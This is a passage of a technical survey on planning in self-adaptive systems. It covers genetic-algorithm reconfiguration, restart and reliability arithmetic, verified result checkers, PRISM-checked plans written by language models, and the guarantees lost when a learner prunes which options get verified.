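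The proof allows the search to take an extremely long time to find the optimum. Suppose a plan has 40 bits and each bit mutates with probability 1/40. If a candidate differs from the optimum in every bit, the probability that one mutation step produces the optimum is 40^−40, or about 10^−64. Real searches are usually much faster because they improve plans gradually, but the theorem would hold even if they could reach the optimum only through that single step.

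Later theory therefore concerns the hitting time, the number of generations before the algorithm first reaches an optimum. *Estimate Hitting Time by Hitting Probability for Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) assumes that the transition probabilities are the same in every generation. This assumption fails if a second machine breaks during the search, because the fitness function then changes.

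### How long the Augsburg algorithm takes

Siefert and colleagues ran 100 tests for each of five line sizes. Every run produced a correct plan, and most plans were optimal.

| Agents | Population | Average generations | Average runtime | Optimal plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 75 | 79 | 0.3 s | 98% |
| 13 | 200 | 201 | 6.5 s | 91% |
| 17 | 750 | 211 | 53.7 s | 91% |
| 21 | 1,500 | 286 | 244.4 s | 83% |
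| 25 | 3,000 | 314 | 855.7 s | 77% |

Going from 9 to 25 agents increases the runtime by a factor of about 2,850. There are four times as many generations, each generation has 40 times as many candidates, and each candidate takes about 18 times as long to process. With 51 agents, a single run with untuned settings took up to 5.5 hours. Siefert and colleagues consider this too long for real use and suggest replanning only the part of the line around the failed machine.

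The constraint solver they had used before was even slower. It took about 6 seconds for 9 agents and 75 seconds for 13, and with more than 20 agents it needed hours or never finished. But it was a general-purpose tool, while the genetic algorithm had mutation rules written for this problem.

An average runtime gives only a weak guarantee that a search will meet a deadline. The average for 17 agents is 53.7 seconds, from which Markov's inequality guarantees only that at most about 11% of searches take longer than eight minutes. Guaranteeing that 99% of searches finish in time would require a deadline of 5,370 seconds, or about an hour and a half. The true share of slow searches may be much smaller, but Siefert and colleagues report only averages and mention that some runs head in the wrong direction and take a long time.

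The perfect success rate over 100 runs also shows only that the failure rate is below about 3%, at 95% confidence. If a run fails with probability p, then 100 runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% at p = 2.95%. Demonstrating a failure rate below one in 10,000 at the same confidence would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. At the average runtimes in the table, those runs would take 19 days of computing for 17 agents and 297 days for 25.

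Even that evidence would apply only to lines like those tested, where every agent had every capability and could pass workpieces to every other agent. Siefert and colleagues expect better results on more restricted lines because the search space is smaller. But removing capabilities also removes valid plans, which could make the remaining ones harder to find.

### What restarts achieve

If a run fails, the managing system can start again with a new random population. Suppose each run succeeds with probability 0.9, as in the tests with a population of 50, and stops within two minutes. Then the probability that r runs all fail is 0.1^r.

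| Runs allowed | Chance of a valid plan | Longest total time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 99% | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 99.9% | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 99.99% | 8 minutes |

The search needs only 1.11 runs on average, so restarts add little to the average time, but the deadline has to allow for the longest case. An eight-minute deadline allows four runs, and a five-minute deadline allows only two. A factory that replans ten times a day would be left without a plan about once in 1,000 days with the eight-minute deadline and about once in ten days with the five-minute one. Four processors could complete all four runs in parallel within two minutes.

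The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that 0.9 applies to the problem at hand. Suppose half of all breakdowns are easy, with a 99% chance of success per run, and half are hard, with an 81% chance. The average is still 90%, but all three runs fail in 0.34% of cases instead of 0.1%, because a hard problem stays hard after a restart. The 90% is also an estimate. If exactly 90 of 100 runs succeeded, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 82% to 95%, and at 82% all three runs fail in about 0.6% of cases.

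A larger population is an alternative to restarts. With 200 candidates instead of 50, all 100 of the Augsburg runs with 17 agents succeeded. Four runs of 50 candidates process the same number of plans per generation and have a calculated success rate of 99.99%. The experiment is too small to show which is more reliable, since 100 successes in 100 runs establish only that the success rate is above about 97%.

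If scoring each candidate plan takes a bounded time, limiting the number of candidates guarantees that the algorithm returns a plan on time. That plan may still be invalid, so the system also needs a fallback.

### Larger adaptation spaces

*Applying Evolutionary Computation Techniques to Address Environmental Uncertainty in Dynamically Adaptive Systems* (Ramirez, 2013) uses a genetic algorithm, Plato, on a far larger space. Plato configures a network that copies data between 25 servers, called data mirrors. Each of the 300 possible links can be on or off and can send data in one of seven ways, ranging from immediate transfer to batches up to 24 hours apart. This gives 2^300 × 7^300 configurations, or about 10^344.

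Plato's fitness function is a weighted sum of scores for cost, performance and reliability, in which the budget is a preference rather than a limit. The cost score is 100 − 100 × cost/budget, so a network that costs 20% more than the budget scores −20. If reliability has twice the weight of cost, a gain of just over ten points in reliability outweighs going from exactly on budget to 20% over it.

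Across 30 trials, Plato found usable networks after about 30 seconds and finished within three minutes. In a separate test, Ramirez kept disabling links, and Plato kept finding new networks until about 90% of the links had failed. After that, too few links remained to connect all the mirrors.

A genetic algorithm cannot distinguish a problem that has no valid plan from a hard one, because in both cases it fails to find a valid plan. For data mirrors, a simple connectivity check can determine whether a valid plan exists. For production lines, an exhaustive constraint solver can do so if it finishes in time. Ramirez reports no trial in which Plato failed to find a usable network when one existed, but notes that a genetic algorithm is not guaranteed to find an optimal or even a viable solution. Thirty successes in 30 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

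Ramirez's companion planner, Hermes, works out the order in which to make the changes. Its design excludes one kind of invalid plan, because mutation can reorder the instructions that a change requires but never delete them.

### How close the plans come to the optimum

*Information Reuse and Stochastic Search* (Kinneer, Garlan and Le Goues, 2021) uses genetic programming, which applies the same kind of search to plans structured as trees. These plans can contain loops and instructions for what to do if a step fails. The first test system was a simulated web service with several data centres, where an attempt to start a server fails 10% of the time.

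One example plan starts a server at centre A. If this works, the plan starts another at centre B, and otherwise it tries A again. Both attempts fail with probability 0.01, exactly one succeeds with probability 0.18, and both succeed with probability 0.81. The plan's fitness is the expected profit:

0.01 × 987.8 + 0.18 × 1,137.3 + 0.81 × 1,526.6 = 1,451.1.

The exhaustive model checker PRISM took 200 seconds to find the most profitable plan. Many settings of the genetic planner came within 0.05% of that profit in much less time, and one came within 0.29% in half a second. With two goals, profit and response time, the genetic planner looks for a set of best compromises instead of a single plan. Its set differed from PRISM's by 9.4% on average and took 751 seconds to compute, while PRISM's took 1,177 seconds.

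These errors are measurements, not bounds. Kinneer and colleagues tried many settings on the same problem, and the 0.05% describes the successful ones. They could also measure the error only where PRISM finished, and with a fourth type of server it ran out of memory in its standard mode. The genetic planner still produced a plan for 16 data centres, a space of about 10^37 states, in about nine minutes, but nobody knows how far that plan is from the optimum.

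The planner penalises invalid actions but does not prevent them, and Kinneer and colleagues chose a penalty of zero for later experiments. The simulator ignores a command that would push a traffic setting beyond its allowed range, so a plan containing such a command can still score well. The plan is harmless only if the real system also ignores the command.

### Starting from old plans

Kinneer and colleagues tried to shorten the search by filling the starting population with copies of an old plan. The result was 3.8% worse than starting from scratch, although a difference of this size could be chance (p = 0.06). The planner spent much of its time scoring the first generation because old plans are long. Each step may succeed or fail, so the time needed to score a plan grows exponentially with its length.

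Kinneer and colleagues then stopped scoring the slowest plans, mixed in short random ones and cut the old plan into fragments. With all three changes, the result was 11.2% better than the original search from scratch. Not scoring the slowest plans also improved the search from scratch by 4.4%, so part of this gain did not come from reuse. In a separate comparison across six kinds of change, reuse never improved the result by more than 2%.

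Reuse helped much more with a simulated team of drones. The drones start at altitude 20 and can detect targets only at altitude 4 or below, so almost every random plan scores zero and the search has no gradual improvements to follow. Kinneer and colleagues calculate that a random starting population of 1,000 plans has a 3.58% chance of containing one that descends far enough, and a population of 10,000 has a 30.53% chance. Restarting is a poor remedy, since the smaller population would need 127 fresh starts for a 99% chance of producing one. Reusing an old plan that already descends avoids the problem, and reuse produced plans about four times as fast as starting from scratch.

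An old plan can also mislead the search. Ye, Chen and Li (2025), in *Distilled Lifelong Self-Adaptation for Configurable Systems*, found that the best configurations of a file compressor were similar for several workloads, while those of a database had little in common. Their planner, DLiSA, checks how much the ranking of configurations changed between earlier workloads. If the rankings were similar enough, it starts from configurations that did well under several past workloads or under recent ones. Otherwise it starts from random configurations.

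Ye and colleagues tested DLiSA on nine real software systems, running each of 93 combinations of system and workload 100 times. It improved performance by a factor of up to 2.29 over existing planners and needed up to 2.22 times fewer resources to find good configurations. Every planner could measure 80 configurations per workload. The measurements came from stored benchmark data, so the experiment did not test what happens when the runtime model is wrong.

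### Recent alternatives to random search

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) replaces random mutation with a language model, which receives a robot plan, the action that failed and the condition that action did not meet, and proposes a repair. On two sets of tasks whose goals used different words from the robot's list of actions, EvoPlan solved 98–100%, while a classical planner solved 44% of one set and none of the other. When the words matched, the classical planner did at least as well.

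Rudolph's argument is hard to apply to such a planner because the argument requires mutation to reach every plan with positive probability. A language model may never propose some plans, particularly if its software discards unlikely words.

*Plan your Self-Adaptation!* (2026) argues for accepting suboptimal plans when plans go out of date quickly. Its robot planner, which is not evolutionary, looks for a good-enough plan, monitors whether the plan remains valid, and replans if it does not. The paper suggests using optimal planning only for the initial plan, since it usually takes more computation each time the robot replans.

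In the drone experiment, PRISM's plans detected about 2.5 more targets per mission than the genetic planner's. But PRISM took around 25 minutes for each step, while the genetic planner took about five when searching from scratch and less than one with reuse.

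## Does checking every plan make an untrusted planner safe?

A planner that sometimes returns invalid plans can still be useful if a trusted component checks each plan before the system applies it. The argument for this design has three premises:

1. The checker is sound, which means that it accepts a plan only if the plan meets the specification.
2. The managed system runs only plans that the checker has accepted.
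3. The managed system is safe while it waits for an accepted plan.

If all three premises hold, every plan that runs is correct, however the planner produced it. The planner can be a genetic algorithm, a neural network or a language model, and engineers can replace one with another without redoing the proof. But the premises don't guarantee that the planner will ever produce an acceptable plan.

### Why checking is easier than planning

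The design is useful mainly because the checker is usually much simpler than the planner. *Ensuring Correct Self-Reconfiguration in Safety-Critical Applications by Verified Result Checking* (Fischer, Nafz and colleagues, 2011) takes the idea of result checking from work that Manuel Blum and other computer scientists began in the late 1980s. One of its examples is factoring. Finding that 83 divides 8,051 takes 23 divisions if the prime numbers are tried in order, but confirming it takes only one.

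Reconfiguring a production line is a constraint satisfaction problem. Such problems are NP-complete in general, so finding a solution may take exponential time, but a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.

The result checker for the Augsburg production lines consists of one small program for each constraint. One program checks that every role uses only capabilities its agent has, by looking for each of the role's capabilities in the agent's list. If 17 agents each apply one capability and have ten available, this takes at most 170 comparisons. The genetic algorithm took almost a minute on average to find a plan for a line of that size.

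Fischer and colleagues used KIV, an interactive theorem prover, to show that this program always terminates and answers "correct" exactly when the constraint holds. The proof has five lemmas of about 25 steps each, and KIV automated 77% of the work. Verifying the constraint solver directly would have meant verifying about 40,000 lines of code. The genetic algorithm cannot be proved correct in this way, because it can return invalid plans. The KIV proof covers a formal version of the checker, which the team then translated into Java with the same structure. The proof does not rule out mistakes in that translation.

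### The Restore Invariant Approach

A sound checker establishes only the first premise. The other two depend on the rest of the system. The Restore Invariant Approach is a method for proving them before deployment. Güdemann, Ortmeier and Reif used an early version to verify a robot production cell, and Güdemann, Nafz and colleagues developed it into a method for specifying and building a class of self-organising systems. *Formal Modeling and Verification of Self-\* Systems Based on Observer/Controller-Architectures* (Nafz, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2013) gives a fuller account.

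The invariant is a logical condition that holds whenever the system works properly. When a fault violates it, the managing system puts the affected parts into a quiescent state, in which they do nothing that could interfere with the reconfiguration. It then searches for a new configuration and lets the parts resume work only when the invariant holds again.

In the production cell, three robots each have a drill, a tool for inserting screws and a screwdriver, and use one tool at a time. Every workpiece needs a hole drilled, a screw inserted and the screw tightened, in that order. The invariant requires that each tool the workpieces need is used by at least one robot, and that every robot has the tool it is supposed to use.

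The three robots can be assigned tools in 27 ways, six of which give each robot a different tool. Suppose robot 1 is drilling and its drill breaks. The invariant fails, and the robots stop. Four of the six assignments are still valid. If the planner proposes one of them, the checker accepts it and the robots resume. If the planner proposes that robot 1 keep drilling, the checker rejects the plan and the robots stay still.

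Nafz and colleagues use rely/guarantee reasoning to prove that the cell behaves this way. In this method, each component guarantees certain behaviour as long as it can rely on certain behaviour from the others. The managing system guarantees that it never releases a robot until the invariant holds, and that it never changes an assignment while the robots are working. The robots guarantee that they stay stopped until released and never change their own assignments. A general theorem combines these guarantees to show that every workpiece that leaves the cell has gone through all three steps in the right order. When the robots are identical, one proof covers any finite number of them, even if robots join or leave during operation.

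Siefert and colleagues write that only the result checker has to be verified. This is true within the planning software, where the search algorithm needs no verification, but the full proof also covers the robots and the software that stops and releases them. A verified checker would do little for safety if a robot could restart on its own.

When the checker rejects a plan, the managing system can rerun a randomised planner. With a deterministic planner, it can add a constraint that forbids the rejected plan or try another algorithm. Fischer and colleagues also built a version of the checker that counts how many agents break each constraint. A genetic algorithm can use these counts to improve its candidate plans.

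The third premise is easy to satisfy in a production cell, because a stopped robot harms nobody. It is harder to satisfy in Nafz and colleagues' second example, a group of small power plants whose combined output must match demand. The plants can't all stop, so they follow the old schedule until a new one is ready, while a separate algorithm makes small corrections to their output. Waiting for the new schedule is safe only if those corrections can cover the gap between supply and demand.

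### EvoChecker: a model checker inside the search

The Augsburg checker tests logical constraints, which a plan either meets or breaks. When a requirement limits a probability, a checker has to calculate that probability. *Synthesis of Probabilistic Models for Quality-of-Service Software Engineering* (Gerasimou, Calinescu and Tamburrelli, 2018) presents EvoChecker, which was built to do this. An engineer writes a probabilistic model of the system and leaves some parameters open, with a permitted range for each. A genetic algorithm fills in the values, and the PRISM model checker analyses each completed model. The algorithm uses the results to select candidates for breeding the next generation.

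One test system trades currency by calling external services, most of which have several providers. EvoChecker chooses which providers to use and in what order to try them. At least 98% of trading workflows must succeed, and EvoChecker searches for options that reduce cost and response time. The other test system is an underwater vehicle that must take at least 500 accurate measurements per 100 metres without using more than 1,000 joules.

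PRISM calculates its results without sampling, so picking the best of thousands of candidates doesn't make the winner's calculated reliability less trustworthy as a description of the model. Each analysed design therefore has a guarantee, but the search isn't guaranteed to find the best design because it examines only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. EvoChecker could analyse up to 5,000 candidates after each change. The last column below multiplies that limit by the average time per candidate.

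| Test system | Possible configurations | Time per candidate | Time for 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle with 5 sensors | about 10^19 | 0.008 s | 38 s |
| Vehicle with 10 sensors | about 10^35 | 0.16 s | 13.5 min |
| Trading, smaller version | about 5 × 10^31 | 0.03 s | 2.6 min |
| Trading, larger version | about 10^65 | 0.10 s | 7.9 min |

Gerasimou and colleagues tested 25 kinds of change, such as failed sensors and slow or unreliable providers, and ran each search 30 times. After every change, EvoChecker found configurations that met the requirements and were better than those from random search. In the harshest trading case, about half of the providers deteriorated at once and the share of successful workflows fell to 72%. The new configuration raised it to about 98.5%, at a higher cost.

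Gerasimou and colleagues had to switch off three of the vehicle's five sensors to compare the results with the true optimum, which left about 2.6 billion configurations. On this reduced system, EvoChecker's average score was within 9% of the optimum, while exhaustive search needed about 100 times as much time and memory. It is unknown how close EvoChecker comes to the optimum in the full-sized systems.

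The experiments assume that each search can finish before the next change. That may be reasonable for a trading service, which can wait safely without a valid configuration by falling back on a mode that places no orders. But a vehicle that has just lost several sensors may not have 13 minutes to wait.

### Verifying plans that a language model writes

*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, October 2026) applies the same argument to language models. In the study, a language model writes plans that can work on many different maps, and PRISM verifies a plan on the current map before every run.

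In the main test, a robot on a square grid must visit three goals in order and avoid a moving obstacle. The robot moves in its chosen direction 70% of the time, slips left 15% of the time, and slips right 15% of the time. It must reach each goal with a probability of at least 0.8, and keep to the order of the goals with at least the same probability. On each of the three legs, it must avoid the obstacle with a probability of at least 0.7.

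The plans are rule lists. A rule consists of a condition and an action, and the software applies the first rule that permits at least one move. One rule, for example, permits any move that

- brings the robot closer to the next goal,
- does not hit a wall or the obstacle,
- does not enter a goal too early, and
- cannot slip onto the obstacle's path or into a later goal.

If no rule permits any move, the list permits every move. The rules use properties such as "closer" instead of coordinates, so the same list can guide a robot on a 6 × 6 grid and on a 20 × 20 one. Arya and colleagues wrote these properties by hand.

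A rule may permit several moves in the same state, so PRISM calculates the worst case over every way of choosing among them. For the probability of reaching a goal, the calculation resembles the one for the packet network, but it takes a minimum over the permitted moves R(s) instead of a maximum over all moves:

V_new(s) = min over a in R(s) of Σ_r P(s, a, r) · V_old(r).

Suppose a rule permits two moves from the starting square, and the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.85 after the first and 0.78 after the second. The worst case is 0.78, so the list fails a required minimum of 0.8, even though a robot that always chose the first move would pass. To avoid such rejections, the software fixes an order of preference before the check, so that each rule permits only its first available move.

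If a list passes every requirement in the worst case, any controller that keeps to the list meets all of them together. PRISM computes lower and upper bounds for each worst case, and the software accepts a list only if the less favourable bound meets the limit.

Before each run, the software builds a model of the new map and makes one of three decisions:

- **Retain.** If the current list passes on the new map, the robot keeps it.
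- **Switch.** Otherwise, PRISM checks every other list in a library, and the software takes the one with the largest safety margin on its weakest requirement, provided that it passes.
- **Generate.** If no stored list passes, the language model writes a new one for this map and three earlier training maps. The software uses the new list and adds it to the library only if PRISM verifies it on the new map.

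In an example from Arya and colleagues, the probability of reaching the second goal before the third must be at least 0.8. The current list has a worst-case probability of 0.793, so the software rejects it, and no stored list passes either. The language model then produces a list with a worst-case probability of 0.822, which the robot uses.

Generation is a loop of writing and checking. The language model proposes a list, PRISM tests it on the training maps, and the software reports where it fails. For up to three failed requirements, the report describes the two states in which runs most often go wrong, the rule that applied there and the risk of each move. In one case, a list avoided the obstacle on the first leg with a probability of only 0.187. The report identified a rule that allowed a downward move with a 15% risk of slipping into the obstacle, and the language model added a condition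 that excluded such moves everywhere. The software runs six or eight of these loops, each with up to seven rounds, and then tries small edits on the best lists. A faster, approximate checker ranks these edits, but the final decision is based on PRISM's results.

### How often the lists pass, and how long it takes

Arya and colleagues wrote or trained the controllers on small maps and tested them on different maps, most of them larger. The table gives the average share of test maps on which PRISM verified each kind of controller. The maps in the last column follow one of three layout patterns, such as rooms joined by doors.

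| Controller | Random maps | Patterned maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule lists by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91.3% | 89.4% |
| Rule lists by GPT-6 Luna | 84.9% | 68.1% |
| Rule lists by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.1% | 94.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.0% | 60.2% |
| Decision trees with the same vocabulary | 57.7% | 59.7% |
| Decision trees with raw coordinates | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The main configuration, with Claude Haiku 5.5, passed on about 90% of unseen maps, compared with at most 77% for the learned controllers. In the other 10% of cases, the robot had no plan but remained safe, because the software never uses a plan that fails the check. When Arya and colleagues replaced PRISM's feedback with fresh attempts from the original prompt, the pass rate on random maps fell from 91.3% to 77.0%.

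Much of the success also comes from the vocabulary, as the two kinds of decision tree show. A team applying the method to a new domain would have to write a new vocabulary, and the study did not test how well the language models would perform with a poorer one.

The method failed on every long game of Pac-Man. A controller passed only if the ghosts would catch Pac-Man with a probability of at most 0.56. Training games lasted 14 to 18 steps, and test games lasted 50 or 100. PRISM verified no controller of any kind on a game longer than 20 steps. The limit was very tight, since at 50 steps it is only 0.009 above the lowest probability any controller can achieve.

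Checking a stored list again took a median of 2.7 seconds, while generating a new one took a median of 808 seconds, about 300 times as long. PRISM can also compute a strategy for a single map without a language model. On the grids, this took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a stored list, but it was faster than generating a new list at every size tested. Generating a list therefore saves time over PRISM only after the list has been used on about nine 10 × 10 maps or three 14 × 14 maps.

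In 36 runs on changing maps, reusing stored lists was enough for 30 or 31, depending on the starting library. With generation switched on, 34 or 35 runs had a verified list. In 36 Pac-Man runs, stored lists were enough for 23, and generation failed on the other 13.

### Where the argument can fail

A checker compares a plan with a model, so an error in the model can make the checker accept a bad plan. Arya and colleagues state that their framework assumes exact models, and some of their plans meet the safety limit by a tiny margin. In Pac-Man games of 20 steps, a final round of edits reduced the calculated probability of capture from 0.662 to 0.559, just under the limit of 0.56. If the real ghosts moved slightly differently from the modelled ones, the guarantee would be false.

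An optimising planner makes this problem worse because it favours plans whose quality the model overestimates. Suppose every provider of a service is 99% reliable, but the model's estimates range from 98.7% to 99.3%. The planner will pick the providers with the highest estimates, so a workflow that calls five services will have a calculated reliability of 96.5% and a true reliability of 95.1%. A checker that requires at least 96% would accept this plan. Exact analysis cannot detect the error, and the managing system can find it only by comparing the model with measurements.

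An incomplete specification has a similar effect. The production cell invariant given above covers tools but not cart routes, so a checker that used it would accept a plan that moves drilling to robot 2 but still sends new workpieces to robot 1. Nafz and colleagues therefore add routing constraints in a fuller version. The grid requirements are complete but weak. They allow a collision with probability 0.3 on each of three legs, so these limits alone would permit a collision in up to 90% of runs, and a robot verified against them would not be safe in a building full of people.

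Even with a perfect model and specification, there may be no acceptable plan. If one of the three robots in the cell fails completely, the other two cannot use three tools at once, so the cell stays stopped. In other cases a plan exists, but the planner doesn't find it. PRISM confirmed that a valid strategy existed for every grid run that Arya and colleagues had to postpone. A planner that never returned a valid plan would satisfy all three premises, and the system would wait forever. Checking therefore ensures that any plan the system uses is correct relative to the model, but not that the system will find one. Nafz and colleagues prove only safety, because each failure uses up some of the redundancy that the next repair would need.

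The check can also take too long. Arya and colleagues stop PRISM after 900 seconds and count the plan as rejected, which preserves correctness but may discard a good plan. If conditions change during the check, an accepted plan may be out of date before the system applies it, so the managing system has to check it again.

These times limit where the method can work. If checks took 2.7 seconds each, a system with eight minutes to decide, like DeltaIoT, could check about 177 stored plans in one cycle. A new plan that takes 808 seconds to generate would arrive too late.

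## What is lost when a learner chooses what gets verified?

Checking all 4,096 of DeltaIoT's options takes longer than one cycle, so some managing systems use adaptation space reduction to shorten the list. A learning component predicts the quality of every option, and the model checker verifies only the promising ones. At 0.2 seconds per option, verifying 25 of them takes five seconds.

Weyns and colleagues distinguish adaptation space reduction from three other approaches to large adaptation spaces: learning to make the decision directly, searching the space, and speeding up verification. In adaptation space reduction, the model checker still examines every option the planner can choose. A wrong prediction by the learner therefore cannot cause an unchecked option to be applied, but it can remove the best option before the model checker examines it.

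### How the reduction works

Quin, Weyns and Gheibi (2023), in *Reducing Large Adaptation Spaces in Self-Adaptive Systems Using Machine Learning*, describe a system called ML2ASR+. It begins with warm-up cycles, in which the model checker verifies as many options as time allows. Each result becomes a training example that pairs an option's settings and the current traffic and noise with the checker's estimate. After the warm-up, every cycle has five steps:

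1. The learner predicts whether each option will meet the limits on packet loss and latency, and how much energy it will use.
2. The software drops the options that it expects to break a limit, and keeps those with the lowest predicted energy use, up to a fixed number.
3. It adds a small sample of the dropped options.
4. The model checker verifies the options on this list, and the planner chooses among them.
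5. The learner trains on the new results.

Without step 3, the learner might never correct a wrong prediction about an option it always drops. Quin and colleagues set the sample at 5%. If the software draws the sample uniformly at random, it rechecks a dropped option after 20 cycles on average, or about three hours.

Quin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 15-mote network for 300 cycles, 45 of them for warm-up. The table compares the method's choices with those of a planner that verified all 216 options.

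| Goals | Options removed | Options left (approx.) | Average difference in packet loss | Average difference in latency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two limits | 56.5% | 94 | 0.045 points | 0.025 points |
| Two limits, least energy, keep 25 | 88.5% | 25 | 0.091 points | 0.073 points |
| Two limits, least energy, keep 10 | 95.4% | 10 | 0.515 points | 0.299 points |

Going from 25 options to 10 saved little more time but made the difference in packet loss almost six times as large. The learner's F1 score, which combines missed options and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, was about 0.75. The differences stayed small despite the learner's errors, probably because several options were nearly as good as the best one. In a service-based system with 13,500 options, the method also cut the number of options by more than 90% with a negligible effect on the goals.

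### Which guarantees survive the cut

Each verified option keeps its guarantee. If the model checker estimates a packet loss of 8% with a margin of one percentage point and 90% confidence, that estimate doesn't depend on why the learner selected the option.

Correcting for comparisons among many options also takes fewer simulation runs when fewer options are verified. Verifying all 4,096 options with 90% confidence that all the estimates are right takes about 232 million runs. Verifying 25 options takes about 780,000, provided that the software picks the 25 before it runs these simulations.

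The planner can no longer make any claim about the unchecked options. It can't rule out that one of them is much better than its choice. When all 25 checked options fail, it also can't conclude that no acceptable option exists, so the system may switch to its failsafe setting and waste energy even though there is a good routing among the other 4,071.

### Deriving a bound on the loss

In their 4,096-option study, Gheibi and colleagues asked how much worse the chosen option can be. Their theorem covers a linear regressor, a statistical model checker and a single goal, such as minimising packet loss. The regressor predicts a value ŷ for each option, and the software keeps those with ŷ at or below a cut-off C.

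**Expected and empirical risk.** Let y be an option's true packet loss according to the runtime model, and ŷ the predicted value. The expected risk r is the squared error (y − ŷ)² averaged over all the situations the system could meet. Nobody can compute r because the distribution of situations is unknown, but the software can compute the empirical risk r_e, which is the average squared error over the m training examples. The square root of r is a typical prediction error in percentage points.

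A regressor can fit its training examples well and still predict badly, especially if it is very flexible. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d measures flexibility. For a family of yes-or-no classifiers, d is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate some set of three points in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all 16, so d = 3. In general, linear functions of n inputs have d = n + 1.

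**The generalisation bound.** A classical result by Vladimir Vapnik limits the gap between the two risks. If the examples are independent and come from one fixed distribution, and every squared error lies between a and b, then with probability at least 1 − η

|r − r_e| ≤ Δ, where Δ = (b − a)·√ν and ν = [d·(ln(2m/d) + 1) − ln(η/4)] / m.

The designer chooses η. More examples reduce Δ, and a more flexible learner increases it.

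**Errors in the training labels.** The regressor trains on the checker's estimate of the true value y, and that estimate may be off by κ. Changing y by κ changes the squared error by about 2(y − ŷ)κ. If packet loss ranges from 0 to U, this is at most 2Uκ. Gheibi and colleagues therefore replace r_e with r′_e, the empirical risk measured on the estimated labels, and widen the gap to Δ′ = Δ + 2Uκ.

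**Surviving the cut.** Call an option near-best if its true packet loss is within √r of the best one. If at least one near-best option survives, the loss from the cut is at most √r. Gheibi and colleagues assume that each prediction is spread evenly over the range from √r below the true value to √r above it. A near-best option then survives with a probability of at least

p = (C − B) / (2√r),

where B is the packet loss of the best option. The system doesn't know B and uses the lowest prediction instead. With n near-best options, the probability that at least one survives is at least 1 − (1 − p)^n.

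In Gheibi and colleagues' example, √r is 5 points, B is 7%, the cut-off C is 10% and there are 25 near-best options. The least favourable of these has a true loss of 12%, so its prediction lies anywhere between 7% and 17% and falls below the cut-off with probability 0.3. The chance that at least one option survives is 1 − 0.7^25, or more than 0.999. If the cut-off drops to 8%, that probability falls to 0.1 and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9^25, which is about 0.93, although they print 0.96.

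**Putting the steps together.** The expected risk is at most r′_e + Δ′, and the final check of the chosen option adds its own error κ. The error for the selected option is therefore at most

√(r′_e + Δ′) + κ

with a probability of at least (1 − η)(1 − α)²(1 − (1 − p)^n), where 1 − α is the checker's confidence. The factor 1 − α appears twice because the checker supplies both the training labels and the final estimate. Without the learner, the error would be κ with confidence 1 − α.

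### The bound with DeltaIoT's numbers

In the experiment, the regressor had 85 inputs, so d = 86. Packet loss ranged from 0 to 100, the checker's error κ was one percentage point, and its confidence was 90%. The learner trained for 30 cycles before the cuts began. Gheibi and colleagues plot the bound as a line and report that the measured errors stay within it, but they don't give the bound's value, η or the number of training examples.

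The formula can still be evaluated under favourable assumptions. Suppose the checker labelled all 4,096 options in each of the 30 cycles, giving 122,880 examples, and the regressor fitted them perfectly, so r′_e = 0. Let η = 0.05.

| Step | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Range of the squared error, b − a | 10,000 |
| ν | 0.0063 |
| Δ | 794 |
| Added for label errors, 2Uκ | 200 |
| √(794 + 200) | 31.5 points |
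| Bound after adding κ | 32.5 points |
| Confidence, at most 0.95 × 0.9² | 77% |

Adding the learner weakens the guarantee from a bound of one percentage point at 90% confidence to a bound of 32.5 points at less than 77% confidence. The plotted line may lie at a different height if it was computed with other values of η or m, but even labelling every option in all 200 cycles of the experiment would leave a bound of about 24 points.

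The measured loss was much smaller, averaging 2.1 points with a standard deviation of 2.7 and a maximum of 10.4. Staying below the bound is therefore weak support for the theorem, since a far worse learner would have stayed below it too. The maximum is still serious, because in a network that must keep packet loss below 10%, a cycle with a 10.4-point loss would leave the planner without an acceptable option, even if the full space contained one.

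The bound is loose mainly because it must hold for every linear function and every distribution of data, including one in which some squared errors reach 10,000. Reducing Δ to 4, which corresponds to a prediction error of two points, would take about 11 billion labelled options. At 4,096 options per 9.5-minute cycle, the network would need 48 years.

More data would not be enough anyway, because the term for label errors does not shrink as data is added, and it alone keeps the bound above 15 points. This term is easy to repair. By the triangle inequality, label errors of at most κ can raise the root-mean-square error by at most κ, so the bound does not need the extra 200 under the square root. With this repair, the bound for 30 training cycles falls only to about 29 points, but it would approach two points with unlimited data.

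### Do the assumptions hold?

The 4,096 examples from one cycle all share the same traffic and the same noise on each link, so together they cover only one situation. Even if the cycles were independent, the training set would contain only 30 independent situations, and Vapnik's result requires more examples than the VC dimension, which is 86. Successive cycles are not independent, and once the cuts begin, the learner's choices determine most of its new examples.

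The theorem also uses an average error as a limit on individual errors, but a root-mean-square error of 5 points permits much larger ones. For an arbitrary distribution, Markov's inequality guarantees only that 95% of errors are below about 22 points. In the experiment, the mean and standard deviation of the loss correspond to a root-mean-square loss of 3.4 points, and the worst loss was three times as large.

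The exponent n assumes that near-best options survive or disappear independently, and this assumption matters more than that of evenly spread errors. Suppose the 25 near-best routings all use one link that the regressor wrongly treats as noisy. The software will then drop them together, and the chance that any survives is closer to p than to 1 − (1 − p)^25. In the example with a cut-off of 8%, p is 10% and 1 − (1 − p)^25 is 93%. An error that raises all 4,096 predictions equally would do no harm in the DeltaIoT experiment, because the cut-off there lies a quarter of the way from the lowest prediction to the median and so rises by the same amount.

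Using the lowest prediction in place of B is also optimistic, because the lowest of thousands of noisy predictions tends to lie below the true minimum. If the best option in the example really loses 9% of packets instead of 7%, p falls from 0.3 to 0.1 even with the cut-off at 10%.

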